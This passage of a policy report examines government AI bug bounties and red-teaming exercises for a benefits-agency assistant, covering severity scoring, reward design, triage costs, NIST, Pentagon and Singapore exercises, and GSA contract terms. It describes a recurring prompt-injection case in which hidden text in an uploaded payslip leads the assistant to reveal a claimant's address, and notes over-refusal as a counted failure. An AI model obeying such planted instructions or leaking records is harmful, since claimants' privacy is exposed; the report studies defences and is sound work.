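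Running more trials doesn't help rare flaws qualify, because the threshold excludes them by design. An error that occurs once in 100 answers has no realistic chance of meeting it, yet would produce 1,000 wrong answers a day in a system that handles 100,000 daily queries. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* similarly objects to OpenAI's threshold on the grounds that a flaw can do substantial damage even if it is reproducible in only one scenario.

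The best defence of the threshold is that it saves reviewers time. A reviewer needs 299 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing, even once, a flaw that appears in 1 per cent of trials. If a person takes two minutes to judge each answer, that takes about ten hours, compared with 20 minutes for a ten-trial test. Software can judge some results, such as whether a planted fake address appears in the reply, but it is less dependable at judging whether an explanation of sick pay would mislead a claimant.

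A 1 per cent error rate can also mean either that the assistant gets any given question wrong once in 100 attempts, or that it always fails on the 1 per cent of questions that come from widowed claimants. A researcher who noticed the second pattern could reproduce the flaw every time by asking as a widow. In their bounty rules, agencies should therefore ask researchers for the narrowest conditions under which a flaw occurs and how often it occurs under them. Agencies could also set a lower threshold for more serious harms, such as one success in 1,000 trials for revealing an address, if the researcher supplies logs and the agency can automate the check.

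### Scoring severity

Microsoft rates the severity of attacks that manipulate a model's response by their security impact, taking into account how easy they are to exploit, and assesses content issues separately. A benefits agency has to compare security flaws with wrong answers because it must use the same staff and money to deal with both. It can compare them by estimating the harm each flaw would cause in a day.

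Let *N* be the exposure, the number of times a day that the conditions for the flaw arise. Let *p* be the frequency, the share of those occasions on which the assistant fails. The expected number of failures is then *N* × *p*. If *h* is the average harm per failure, the expected daily harm is:

*S* = *N* × *p* × *h*

The agency has to choose the units of harm, which is a policy judgement and can't be derived from a formula. In the example below, a harm of 1 means a claimant has to ring the agency to correct a misunderstanding, 10 means a late payment, and 1,000 means a stranger learns a claimant's address. The exposure figures are also assumptions.

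| Finding | Exposure per day | Frequency | Harm | Score | Likely result under a 50% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misstates a rule and delays a payment | 100,000 questions | 1% | 10 | 10,000 | Rejected |
| A payslip attack reveals an address | 5 attempts | 60% | 1,000 | 3,000 | Accepted |
| Coaxing produces rude language | 50 attempts | 90% | 0.1 | 4.5 | Accepted, unless the rules exclude it |

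Judged by reproducibility alone, the rude language comes first and the misstated rule last. The severity score reverses that order.

The inputs to the score are often uncertain. If a reviewer sees three failures in 300 trials, the best estimate of the frequency is 1 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent. That uncertainty alone could change the score about fourteenfold. Sorting flaws into bands, each covering a tenfold range, is therefore more sensible than treating a score of 3,000 as worse than one of 2,500.

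Exposure is even harder to estimate for attacks, because it depends on what attackers choose to do. Five payslip attacks a day could become 500 after someone publishes the method, which would raise the score from 3,000 to 300,000. The agency should estimate exposure as if the method were already public, since it may soon be. An average can also understate rare, severe harm. A flaw that could expose every claimant's record belongs in the top band even if the agency thinks an attack is unlikely, because a low estimate may only reflect a lack of testing.

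### Choosing a reward scheme

Paying per flaw works best for software vulnerabilities, which researchers can usually tell apart and suppliers can fix one by one. In July 2026 GitHub (2026) replaced its price ranges with fixed sums, from $250 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one in its public programme. The company found that ranges created uncertainty for researchers and extra work for its staff. Fixed prices would also suit an agency that has to account for public money, though people would still argue about how severe a flaw is. The security company Sophos runs its bounty through an outside platform partly because of disagreements over reproducibility, severity and scope.

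Paying per flaw encourages people to split one jailbreak or prompt injection discovery into many reports. Ten wordings of the same hidden instruction could earn ten payments. Most bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw, but Google found it hard to write rules for when two jailbreaks are the same. Paying only the first reporter also encourages people to file common findings as soon as a programme opens. Bugcrowd now acts against researchers who automate this without demonstrating any impact.

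An agency could instead pay per class of flaw. It might make one large payment for showing that hidden text in uploaded documents can redirect the assistant, and smaller ones for variants that defeat the fix. To decide whether two reports belong to the same class, reviewers could ask whether the same fix would stop both. This is easier to judge for a filter than for a model, where nobody may know until the developer has retrained it. Researchers may also object if the agency defines a class so broadly that one early report uses up the reward. Microsoft's rules allow it to withhold payment for a whole pattern of vulnerability while it investigates a broad fix. This saves money but gives researchers little reason to show that the problem is worse than Microsoft thinks.

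Payment by rank suits reports of biased or inaccurate answers, because a body of evidence is more useful than one example. The agency sets aside a fixed sum, judges the contributions after the closing date and pays for the best. It knows its maximum cost from the start, and may be able to use its legal authority to award prizes. Duplicates matter less because judges can credit the more thorough of two similar studies. However, researchers might do weeks of work and receive nothing, and a serious flaw could go unreported until the closing date unless the rules require people to report it at once.

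The agency's own money also matters most for these answers, because the companies seldom pay for reports of them. Google directs reports of content issues to the feedback buttons in its products, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Microsoft accepts them through its portal but ordinarily pays no bounty. A wrong appeal deadline affects one agency's claimants, so the developer has little commercial reason to pay for the report.

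Before offering a reward, the agency has to write down what counts as a correct answer. Suppose a claimant describes an unusual working pattern, the assistant tells her that she probably doesn't qualify, and two experienced caseworkers disagree about whether that is right. A researcher who reports the answer has found an unclear rule but hasn't shown a flaw in the assistant. The agency might still want to pay a small sum, since the assistant should have sent her to a caseworker, but that would be fair only if the agency had already specified when the assistant must refer a question to a person.

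Some programmes also reward suggested remedies. OpenAI's highest safety reward requires a clear set of recommended steps or mitigations. Researchers can now generate such suggestions with AI, but the suggestions may be wrong. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* reported that, in tests by the software company 1Password, 49.3 per cent of AI-written patches left at least one existing route of attack open. An agency would do better to pay for a remedy only after the supplier has tested it.

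### Triage costs and the flood of AI-written reports

Rewards may be the smaller part of a bounty's cost. Suppose the benefits agency receives 500 reports, of which 50 are valid and new, a slightly lower share than Hack the Pentagon's one in nine. The average reward is $2,500. Staff time costs $100 an hour, and staff spend half an hour reading each report and three hours testing each of the 200 most plausible. The flood column assumes that the number of reports rises by 334 per cent, as Bugcrowd's queue did, that none of the extra reports is valid, and that one in ten of them looks plausible enough to test.

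| Cost | Normal volume: 500 reports | Flood: 2,170 reports |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | $25,000 | $108,500 |
| Full tests | $60,000 | $110,100 |
| Rewards for 50 flaws | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| Total | $210,000 | $343,600 |
| Cost per valid flaw | $4,200 | $6,872 |

The budget excludes the operator's fee and the cost of repairs. The extra reports raise triage from 40 to 64 per cent of that total without adding any valid flaws. A rule requiring a working demonstration would save $62,500 if it let staff dismiss 1,500 of the reports in five minutes each instead of 30. The agency would lose part of that benefit if the rule also deterred researchers with real findings, a danger that Oyama and colleagues modelled.

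Bugcrowd traced some of the flood to novices who let AI agents write their reports and to automated systems that file in bulk. It also found security firms sending thin reports from multiple accounts, apparently to train their own AI systems on its reviewers' decisions to accept or reject them. An agency's reviewers could end up doing the same unpaid work for another company. Bugcrowd now permanently bans accounts that submit reports for this purpose. Anyone with ten invalid reports must prove their identity before filing more, and ten in a row can bring a 30-day suspension if the reports came from unchecked AI output.

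AI does not account for all the poor reports. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20 per cent of the project's submissions in 2025 were AI-generated junk and only about 5 per cent were genuine vulnerabilities. Most of the rest were invalid for other reasons or came from people he could only suspect of using AI. Even if curl's volunteers had been able to enforce a rule against AI-written reports, the project would still have received many bad ones.

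Such a rule would also turn away good work, because AI tools find many real flaws. TechRadar reported that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its March 2026 monthly update and 966 in its September update, after it had begun using an advanced Anthropic model. GitHub welcomes AI-assisted research but holds the person who files a report responsible for checking it. In May 2026 it began requiring a working demonstration of the harm, and it replaced cash with branded merchandise for minor findings that lead to a change but pose no significant risk.

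Two months later GitHub split its bounty in two. Researchers without a sufficient record may file up to four reports in the public programme while they build one. Those who have found one critical flaw, two high-severity flaws, or a larger number of lesser ones can join a private tier, where a critical flaw earns at least $30,000 instead of $10,000. This concentrates money and attention on people whose reports are usually sound. A benefits agency might find it too restrictive for reports of wrong answers, since a welfare adviser who knows the sick-pay rules well may never have reported a software vulnerability.

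On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software and promised an update in early 2027 (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). It has also cut many rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser, some of them tenfold according to researchers, though it expects to pay out more in total this year (SecurityWeek). Intel suspended its bounty too, but has not confirmed that AI-generated reports were the reason (Tom's Hardware, *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*).

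OpenAI and Microsoft pay more for better reports. OpenAI's new scale can add 15 per cent for a reproducible demonstration. Microsoft pays a tenth of the normal sum for an incomplete report, so a $30,000 critical flaw earns $3,000 if the researcher leaves out required details. Neither measure penalises someone who files hundreds of worthless reports in the hope that one succeeds, so an agency would still need to limit submissions. Capping submissions from unproven accounts, while paying in full anyone who supplies a working demonstration, would protect the agency's reviewers without requiring a welfare adviser to have a record in computer security.

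## What government exercises have found so far

Governments have begun using outsiders to test AI models, and people with no technical training have found flaws quickly. There is much less evidence that anyone fixed those flaws. Most of the exercises were one-off events, and several tested a model or task set up for the occasion instead of a system that an agency was using. Only the Pentagon's bias bounty clearly paid people for what they found, and it soon had problems with scoring and triage.

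### The Pentagon's bias bounty

CDAO ran a bias bounty from January to 27 February 2024. Participants chatted with an open-source language model and pressed a button to report a biased answer. They had to invent plausible military tasks, such as choosing officers for training, because the department was not using the model for any real ones. According to HSToday, participants needed no coding experience.

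Nextgov reported that the department put up $24,000, which the software firm ConductorAI and the bounty operator Bugcrowd would distribute using a scoring rubric. The rules defined bias as a disproportionate impact on a group that federal law protects.

The winner, a security researcher who worked at GitHub, described the contest in securingdev's *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. The first 35 people to produce five valid findings qualified for a second round, where the top three won most of the money. If 35 people did qualify, the first round produced at least 175 valid findings, and the whole fund comes to at most $137 per finding. The other 32 finalists would have shared less than $12,000, an average of under $375 each. The testing was cheap for the sponsor, but the winner submitted 150 findings, and few people would do that much work again for a few hundred dollars.

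When the winner asked which companies' proposals should go forward, the model regularly chose those led by men with traditional English names. It discriminated against pregnant women, and it favoured young men for a medical research project even when told to pick a diverse group. The people in these tests were fictional, so the results show the model's tendencies but not how often the department would have acted on them.

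Reviewers rejected some findings because the model had hedged, for example by calling women "likely" to be caretakers. Other findings passed the reproduction check, but the client then decided, without explanation, that the answers were not biased. In about a dozen cases Bugcrowd gave a finding a lower priority than ConductorAI's score implied, and when the winner asked for a correction, the finding was rejected. ConductorAI then changed some of the rules just before the second round. This is the account of one competitor, who had less reason than most to exaggerate, having come first. An agency could catch many such disagreements before launch by having the operator, the scorer and its own staff separately grade the same 50 sample reports.

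The winner also recorded the model choosing the same three people out of five ten times in a row, and put the odds of this happening by chance at less than 0.06 per cent. The odds are actually one in a billion, because there are ten possible trios and the last nine choices must all match the first. But repetition proves only that the model is consistent. It might always pick the first three names on the list. To show bias, a researcher has to swap the names or sexes, keep the qualifications the same, and see whether the choice changes. The winner moved towards this method during the contest, holding most details constant and varying one or two. A bounty on biased answers could require this method from the start.

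Afterwards ConductorAI and Bugcrowd debriefed the winner, who urged them to explain their decisions and to announce when they had seen enough findings of one type. The department had said only that it "may" use the outcome for further research, best practices and policy recommendations. It does not appear to have published the number of valid findings or any resulting changes. Bugcrowd also sells bias assessments to other customers, and pays researchers according to a finding's severity once the customer has approved it. A customer that rejected findings without giving reasons would frustrate researchers in the same way.

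CDAO had announced this as the first of two bias bounties, the second to follow soon. MilitarySpot's *CDAO Launches First DoD AI Bias Bounty* (2024) named another partner, BiasBounty.AI, but there appears to be no public record of the second taking place. The department later described the first as part of its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming programme. The next exercise it announced under that name concerned military medicine and relied on volunteers.

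### The military medicine pilot

In autumn 2024, more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts from the US military tested three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice, two jobs the Department of Defense was considering for AI. The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise for the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and the military's health agencies. The department's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* (2025) reports "over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases".

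That number is hard to interpret because the department has not publicly defined a finding. The word "potential" suggests that nobody had confirmed all the findings. If ten doctors noticed that a model left drug allergies out of its summaries, the total might count that as one finding or ten. The 800 findings average about four per participant, but nobody can work out how often the models failed without knowing the number of conversations. The department also did not say how the findings divided between the models, or between summaries and advice.

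A count of distinct flaws would have been more useful, especially if the organisers had also recorded which participants found each one. The overlap between two groups helps to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one group of clinicians finds *n*₁ distinct flaws, a second finds *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists. A standard estimate of the total is:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If two groups list 60 and 50 flaws, with 15 in common, the estimated total is 200. Together the groups have found 95, so about 105 remain. If the lists have 40 flaws in common, the estimate falls to 75 and only about five remain. The formula assumes that the groups work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Some flaws are obvious to everyone, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate, so the true total is probably higher.

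A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the findings included demographic bias, but gave few other details (*Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’*, 2025). The spokesperson also declined to name the models, saying the organisers had masked their identities to prevent bias and keep the data anonymous. Masking is good practice during testing, since a doctor who trusts one company may judge its model more kindly. It is a weaker reason to withhold the names after the scores are in, particularly from other agencies that might buy the same models.

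Patient privacy would not have prevented publication either, because the participants used fictional cases. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* describes a similar event outside the military, whose organisers released a dataset of the prompts with human annotations. They put at least one clinician and one computer scientist at each table. They found that the clinicians contributed realistic and ethically difficult cases, while the technical participants knew how to test the model's limits. The benefits agency could pair caseworkers with security researchers in the same way.

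The department has not said whether it rejected any of the three models or whether a developer changed one. Neither use had begun, so it had nothing to repair or withdraw. It planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors, and to write a playbook for similar exercises elsewhere in the department. The benchmarks could be the most lasting result, because an agency can rerun them on each new model. But they would tend to measure the faults of 2024 models, and a vendor that had seen the questions could train its model to pass. An agency that builds such a benchmark should keep some questions secret and add new ones as people report new kinds of failure.

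The Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) likewise said that the findings would shape policy. In late 2025 the Defense Health Agency released, on a limited basis, a tool that records and analyses conversations, but there is no public sign that the pilot influenced the tool's selection or design. Crowdsourced testing may have continued in some form, since a keynote by Johnson (2025) listed red-teaming of frontier models among the department's work on AI assurance.

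The pilot was more like a trial before purchase. It was not a bounty, because the testers were the department's own people and there was no mention of rewards for them. A benefits agency could run a similar trial with its caseworkers while it is still choosing between suppliers. If the results were bad, it would lose only what it had spent on the trial.

### NIST's public exercises

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published far more about its pilot, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST tested the applications in the three ways set out in its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024). It ran a fixed list of prompts, had people attack the applications, and had others use them normally.

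Humane Intelligence recruited attackers from the general public. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 did (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). In September and October 2024, they tried to make three language models fail at everyday tasks. The attackers tried to get a meal planner to ignore dietary restrictions, a travel adviser to invent places or routes, and a television guide to reveal the end of a series. NIST chose the television task as a harmless substitute for leaking private or dangerous information.

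NIST counted a failure when an application released forbidden information, and also when it withheld information it was allowed to give. Few company bounties pay for reports of excessive caution, but it matters to a public service. If the benefits assistant refuses to explain sick pay because the question mentions a medical condition, the claimant is no better off than if it had given a wrong answer.

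Even trained reviewers struggled to decide when a model had failed, and in a bounty each undecided case could become a dispute over money. NIST (2025) reported 964 judgements by four annotators. In 223 of these, the annotator answered "no" or "unable to determine" to an earlier question and so never reached the question of whether the application had broken its rules. In the other 741, the annotators answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times (15 per cent). NIST called a smaller set "calibrated", which suggests that the annotators had first agreed on their standards. In that set, they answered yes 49 times and no 218 times, with no undecided cases.

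The three methods used in ARIA also gave different results. NIST combined the annotators' judgements and the testers' questionnaire answers into risk scores from 0 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest), and published three examples.

| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Attack by testers | Normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application A, travel advice | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Application B, television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
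| Application C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warned against comparing the applications because each did a different task. But for any one application, the testing method changed the result considerably. Fixed prompts made the travel adviser look almost free of risk and the meal planner look worse than human testers found it. The lists of fixed prompts were very short, with five for travel, three for television and eight for meals, so one or two bad answers could change a score a lot.

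The television guide scored worse in normal use than under attack because the users' own opinions, at 5.00, pushed the normal-use score up. The annotators rated the two kinds of conversation almost equally, at 3.58 for normal use and 3.75 for attacks. Users may have noticed spoilers that the annotators missed, or may have been harder to please. Either way, a bounty that rewards only clever attacks would miss this dissatisfaction, so an agency would also need complaints or user surveys.

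In October 2024 Humane Intelligence invited the 30 highest scorers to a second exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Four companies had applied to have their systems tested, and the targets were generative AI office tools, including one that made videos from text and one that answered questions about documents. These tools resemble the benefits assistant more than a television guide does. The testers split into two teams and worked through six categories of risk from NIST's guidance. They also had to judge whether the guidance was useful for planning an attack.

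One tester with a humanities doctorate wrote in *Red Teaming 2* that plain language was often enough to get around the safeguards. The tester also described talking to engineers from Microsoft, Meta and other developers at the event. Companies that send engineers can start fixing flaws the same day. But the companies that volunteer may be the ones most confident in their products, so the results could understate the flaws in systems from companies that didn't take part.

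The public has not seen the official results. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reported a total of 139 new ways to break the systems. The same tester confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the group had written a report that never came out, and hinted that the change of administration in January 2025 was the reason. A year later, Kennedy and colleagues, who include organisers of the exercise, still described the sponsor as an undisclosed government partner. They argued that such events produce meaningful results, but their paper describes the design without saying how many flaws were found. Without the report, other customers of the four companies cannot tell whether the flaws affect them.

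NIST has continued with the method, and in September 2026 it published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations, which an agency could use to design its own.

### Singapore's challenges

Singapore has moved from testing models to testing the applications built on them. In its 2026 challenge, participants looked for ways to make generative AI applications leak data, as the payslip attack does. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries took part, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). IMDA, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, is the government agency that regulates and promotes the country's digital economy.

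Singapore's first challenge, in late 2024, tested AI models for cultural stereotypes. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence brought together 54 experts in languages and culture from nine Asian countries, and more than 300 other people took part online. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, and two models designed for multilingual use, Aya and SEA-LION. Campaign Asia reported 1,335 successful exploits by the experts. The online participants submitted 3,104, of which the organisers confirmed 1,887.

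The organisers in Singapore accepted 61 per cent of the online reports, compared with 12 per cent in Hack the Pentagon. These rates are not a fair comparison of how careful the participants were, because the Pentagon's figure excludes duplicates, while Singapore's might include several reports of the same stereotype in the same model. A bounty that paid for each of Singapore's 1,887 confirmed exploits could have spent most of its money on duplicates.

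The organisers also found that 86.1 per cent of the bias incidents took only a single prompt. Ordinary users might well run into these flaws without trying, and a reviewer could check them without replaying a long conversation. The figure covers only successful attempts, so it does not show how likely a single prompt was to produce a biased answer.

According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), participants had more successful exploits in regional languages than in English. This suggests weaker safeguards in those languages, but the totals also depend partly on how often people tried. If testers succeeded in 270 of 900 attempts in regional languages and 120 of 300 in English, the regional languages would have more exploits but a lower success rate, 30 per cent against 40. An agency whose claimants write in several languages should record every attempt, including failures.

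Singapore had a better way of deciding what counts as problematic behaviour than the Pentagon's bias bounty did. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a study based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, examines who gets to define such behaviour. In the bias bounty, the client made the final decision, sometimes without giving a reason. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* explains that experts from each country met in online workshops before the challenge and agreed on how stereotypes appear there, so participants could see in advance what would count. The benefits agency could similarly hold a workshop where caseworkers and claimants' advisers agree on examples of harmful answers before the bounty opens.

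IMDA published its results in February 2025, three months after the event. It aimed to alert developers to blind spots and urge them to fix their models, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models*. There appears to be no public list of what the developers changed in response. Later versions may behave better, but without a retest nobody can tell whether the challenge contributed.

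Other governments, including the UK's, have taken part less directly. In a contest at the DEF CON hacking conference, participants attacked OLMo, an open model protected by a second model acting as a filter. Judges assessed each flaw report, as reviewers would in a bounty. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, participants could use Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Safety Institute, and its automated tests greatly helped those who tried it. With a tool like this, researchers can run an attack hundreds of times and report its success rate, which is difficult to do by hand in a chat window.

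### How much applies to a standing bounty

| Exercise | What people tested | Comparison | Public results | Public record of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon bias bounty, 2024 | An open-source model on invented military tasks | None known | No totals found | None found |
| Military medicine pilot, 2024 | Three models on fictional cases | Between models, but unpublished | A total of over 800 | None found |
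| NIST's ARIA pilot, 2024 | Submitted applications on substitute tasks | Fixed prompts, attacks and normal use | Detailed report | None found |
| Arlington exercise, 2024 | Office tools from four companies | None known | No official report | None found |
| Singapore challenge, 2024 | Four general-purpose models | Between English and regional languages | Detailed report | None found |

None of these exercises tested an assistant in daily use at an agency, with the agency's own records and filters attached. The Arlington exercise came closest, but the testers worked through an interface built for the event. Tests on a stand-in can show that a model tends to follow hidden instructions or favour men, and products built on that model may share those tendencies. Testers would need the agency's own system to find out whether the reseller's filter would have stopped the payslip attack, or whether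 the assistant could reach another claimant's address.

The bias bounty is the best evidence on how people respond to payment, because the other exercises did not clearly pay by results. It suggests that a small prize fund can attract enough reports to strain the reviewers. It does not show that payment produced better findings than an unpaid exercise would have, since nobody ran the two side by side on the same model. An agency could test this by randomly assigning people to paid and unpaid groups that work at the same time. Opening its test accounts to volunteers for a month and then offering rewards the next month would be a less fair comparison, because the volunteers would find the easiest flaws first.

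The one-off events are better evidence about how to recruit testers. NIST's open qualifier identified 30 strong testers among 457. A bounty restricted to people with a track record in security would have missed one of them, a humanities graduate. An agency could hold a similar contest on a harmless task and give the best performers access to the real assistant. The events' results on particular models go out of date more quickly. Developers have long since replaced the 2024 versions of Claude and Llama, so the number of exploits against those versions is little guide to the security of what an agency would buy today.

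No one has yet publicly tested whether government AI bounties lead to repairs. An agency could start by saving every accepted attack, rerunning them all each time the supplier changes the model, and publishing the share that still work. A falling share would not prove that the bounty caused the improvement, because developers also fix flaws they find themselves. To check, the agency could withhold a random half of the less dangerous findings from the supplier for one release. If the supplier fixed no more of the reported half than of the withheld half, the reports probably made little difference.

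## Contract terms that oblige a supplier to allow outside testing

The Pentagon's bias bounty used an open-source model, so it needed no supplier's permission, and the four companies whose tools people attacked at Arlington had volunteered. A benefits agency that wants outsiders to attack the assistant it uses can't count on an open-source model or a willing supplier. It needs a participation clause, a contract term that requires the supplier to allow testing of its product in a government bounty.

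Among US civilian contract terms, clause 552.239-7001 from the General Services Administration (GSA) comes closest to obliging a supplier to allow outside testing. GSA runs many of the contracts through which agencies buy technology. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and lets the government run automated tests on the language models it buys. GSA did not write it for bounties, and an outside researcher would have trouble relying on it.

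### Why the agency's permission is not enough

Commercial terms commonly forbid customers to bypass a model's safeguards or probe the service for weaknesses, which is what a bounty pays people to do. Developers have a reason for the ban, since a researcher's prompts look much like an attacker's. If a researcher sent the payslip attack 100 times to measure how often it works, the developer's monitoring might suspend the account. If a reseller runs the whole assistant through that account, every claimant could lose access.

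The terms can also bind the researcher directly. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) defines commercial supplier agreements to include terms of service that appear on a screen during registration. A researcher who clicks "accept" to open a test account may be promising the developer not to do the testing the agency is paying for.

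The reseller can waive its own terms but not the developer's. If its contract with the agency permits "adversarial testing of the assistant", that covers attacks on the reseller's filters and standing instructions, but an attack that gets past them also uses the developer's service. If the developer objects, the agency may have a claim against the reseller for promising something it could not deliver, but the researcher still has no permission from the developer.

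Resellers say they have little chance of getting model developers to agree to outside testing. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) describe the major model providers' terms as standardised and non-negotiable. The Coalition represents firms that sell to the government and wanted lighter duties for them, so it had a motive to stress how little bargaining power they have. But BSA, the software industry's trade association, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, took the same view. Its *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026) argue that contractors generally have "no contractual leverage" over developers, who often have no relationship with the government contract.

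### From the March draft to the final clause

GSA circulated a draft of the clause in March 2026, published a revision on 17 June and issued the final version on 28 September. It introduced the clause through a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. New GSA solicitations must now include the clause where it applies. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts, but the rules Koses approved require "appropriate consideration", which means giving the supplier something in return.

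The final clause covers purchases where a language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, lists chatbots and generative assistants among the products covered. The clause would cover the benefits assistant if the agency bought it through a GSA contract. An agency that buys another way could copy the wording.

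| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests | Automated, at any time, with the government's own benchmarks | Automated, with benchmarks the government need not normally disclose | Automated, for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors the government chooses |
| Tools | Supplier provides tools and interfaces for the tests | Supplier provides automated tooling | A documented interface to a record of the system's steps |
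| New models | Reasonable effort to give 30 days' parallel access to major versions, 15 to minor ones | 30 days' notice of material changes; reasonable efforts for version changes | 30 days' notice of material changes; best efforts to provide a successor when the developer retires a model |
| Weakened safeguards | Notice within seven days | Notice within seven days | Notice within seven days, if the change is material |
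| Precedence | Over the terms of the supplier and its service providers | Over the supplier's terms | Over the supplier's terms, including click-through agreements |
| Flow-down | Supplier answers for its service providers | Separate clauses for four supply-chain roles | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
| Suspension | Until the supplier resolves performance problems | Until the supplier resolves performance problems | At any time |
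| Liability for decommissioning | No cap | A cap, with the percentage left blank | 25 per cent of the affected order |

The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a right to test the system "as deployed and configured for government users". That would have included the reseller's filters and the link to the case files, where the payslip attack does its damage. The final wording, quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, refers to assessments of "the LLM", which a reseller might argue means the model alone. It more plausibly means the whole system, since the clause applies to assistants and chatbots, but an agency can avoid the dispute by naming the whole assistant in its order. The agency should also check the official text, GSA's memo RGO-2026-01, to see whether the supplier still has to provide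 testing tools. An interface that shows what the assistant did in past conversations would not by itself let the agency run thousands of new ones.

The March draft was the most useful for testing new versions. An agency that ran each of 50 saved attacks 300 times, at ten seconds a run, would finish in under two days using a single account, well within even the 15-day window for minor versions. The final clause can leave less time when the developer retires a model. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the reseller has five business days to pass on the developer's notice and must use its best efforts to provide the successor. If the developer gave 14 days' notice, the agency might have a week left to test the replacement.

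In all three versions, the seven-day period for giving notice of weakened safeguards starts when the supplier identifies the change. A reseller that never tests the model after an update may identify nothing and so never give notice. The agency would learn more by rerunning its saved attacks than by relying on the notice.

If a test goes badly, the agency's main power is to suspend use of the model, which the final clause lets it do at any time without first showing a performance problem. Suspension puts pressure on the reseller, but it also takes the assistant away from claimants, so the agency is unlikely to use it over a moderate flaw. Liability is a weaker threat because, on a $2 million order, the reseller would owe at most $500,000 towards decommissioning, and only if the agency had terminated the order for cause.

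### What industry objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. It does not appear to have answered them individually, so readers have to infer its response to each objection from the final text. FedScoop's *'Hallelujah'* reports a general reply from a spokesperson, who said GSA was reducing duplicate burdens and making the clause more commercially workable. Koses's memo advises readers to use AI tools to compare the old and new rules, since GSA does not expect to post marked-up changes.

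The flow-down requirement drew the most sustained criticism. The June draft required suppliers to impose separate clauses on the model's developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider. Suppliers could show due diligence through those clauses or signed attestations. The Coalition replied that the major developers would accept neither. It asked GSA to accept published security certificates instead, and to excuse a supplier whose developer refused to cooperate. The Professional Services Council, another contractors' association, welcomed several other revisions but called the obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (PSC 2026).

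GSA dropped the four companion clauses. Flow-down now applies only to subcontractors that perform AI work and handle government data. Suppliers must make "best efforts" to vet these subcontractors, and can now rely on existing audit and certification material as well as attestations. GSA did not grant the general excuse the Coalition wanted, so the supplier remains responsible for carrying out the clause.

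The chip company Nvidia had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That is sensible for data protection, because a company that never receives claimants' records can't leak them, but it causes a problem for testing. In the running case, the cloud host operates the model and may never send a prompt to the developer. The developer would then probably fall outside the flow-down requirement, even though the researchers need its permission most.

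BSA objected to the tests themselves. The June draft set no limit on their frequency or method, and let the government keep its benchmarks secret unless it took adverse action against the supplier. BSA wanted advance notice and public, widely accepted tests, and pointed out that many suppliers lacked the kind of tooling GSA expected. GSA kept its right to test. BSA has a fair point that a supplier can't build to a standard it has never seen. The agency could address this by publishing the requirement, such as accurate answers on appeal deadlines, while keeping the test questions secret.

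"Unsolicited ideological content" is harder to defend. The final clause still lets the government test for it, but Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told FedScoop that she didn't know exactly what it meant. Researchers wouldn't know either, and an agency that paid for findings in that category would repeat the disputes of the Pentagon's bias bounty, in which the client rejected answers without explaining why.

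GSA conceded more on other points. The Coalition complained that suppliers can't report changes a developer hasn't told them about, so GSA now counts the deadline for reporting retired models from the developer's notice. The June draft required a report within 72 hours of any known breach of the clause, however minor. Under the final clause, the breach must be material and the supplier must actually know of it. The Coalition also said that bidders could not price their risk while the liability cap was blank, and GSA added the 25 per cent figure. BSA feared that the logging rules would force companies to disclose a model's private reasoning. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the final version requires only a summary of the steps the system records. That summary should still help a reviewer of the payslip attack, who needs to see which case file the assistant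 opened.

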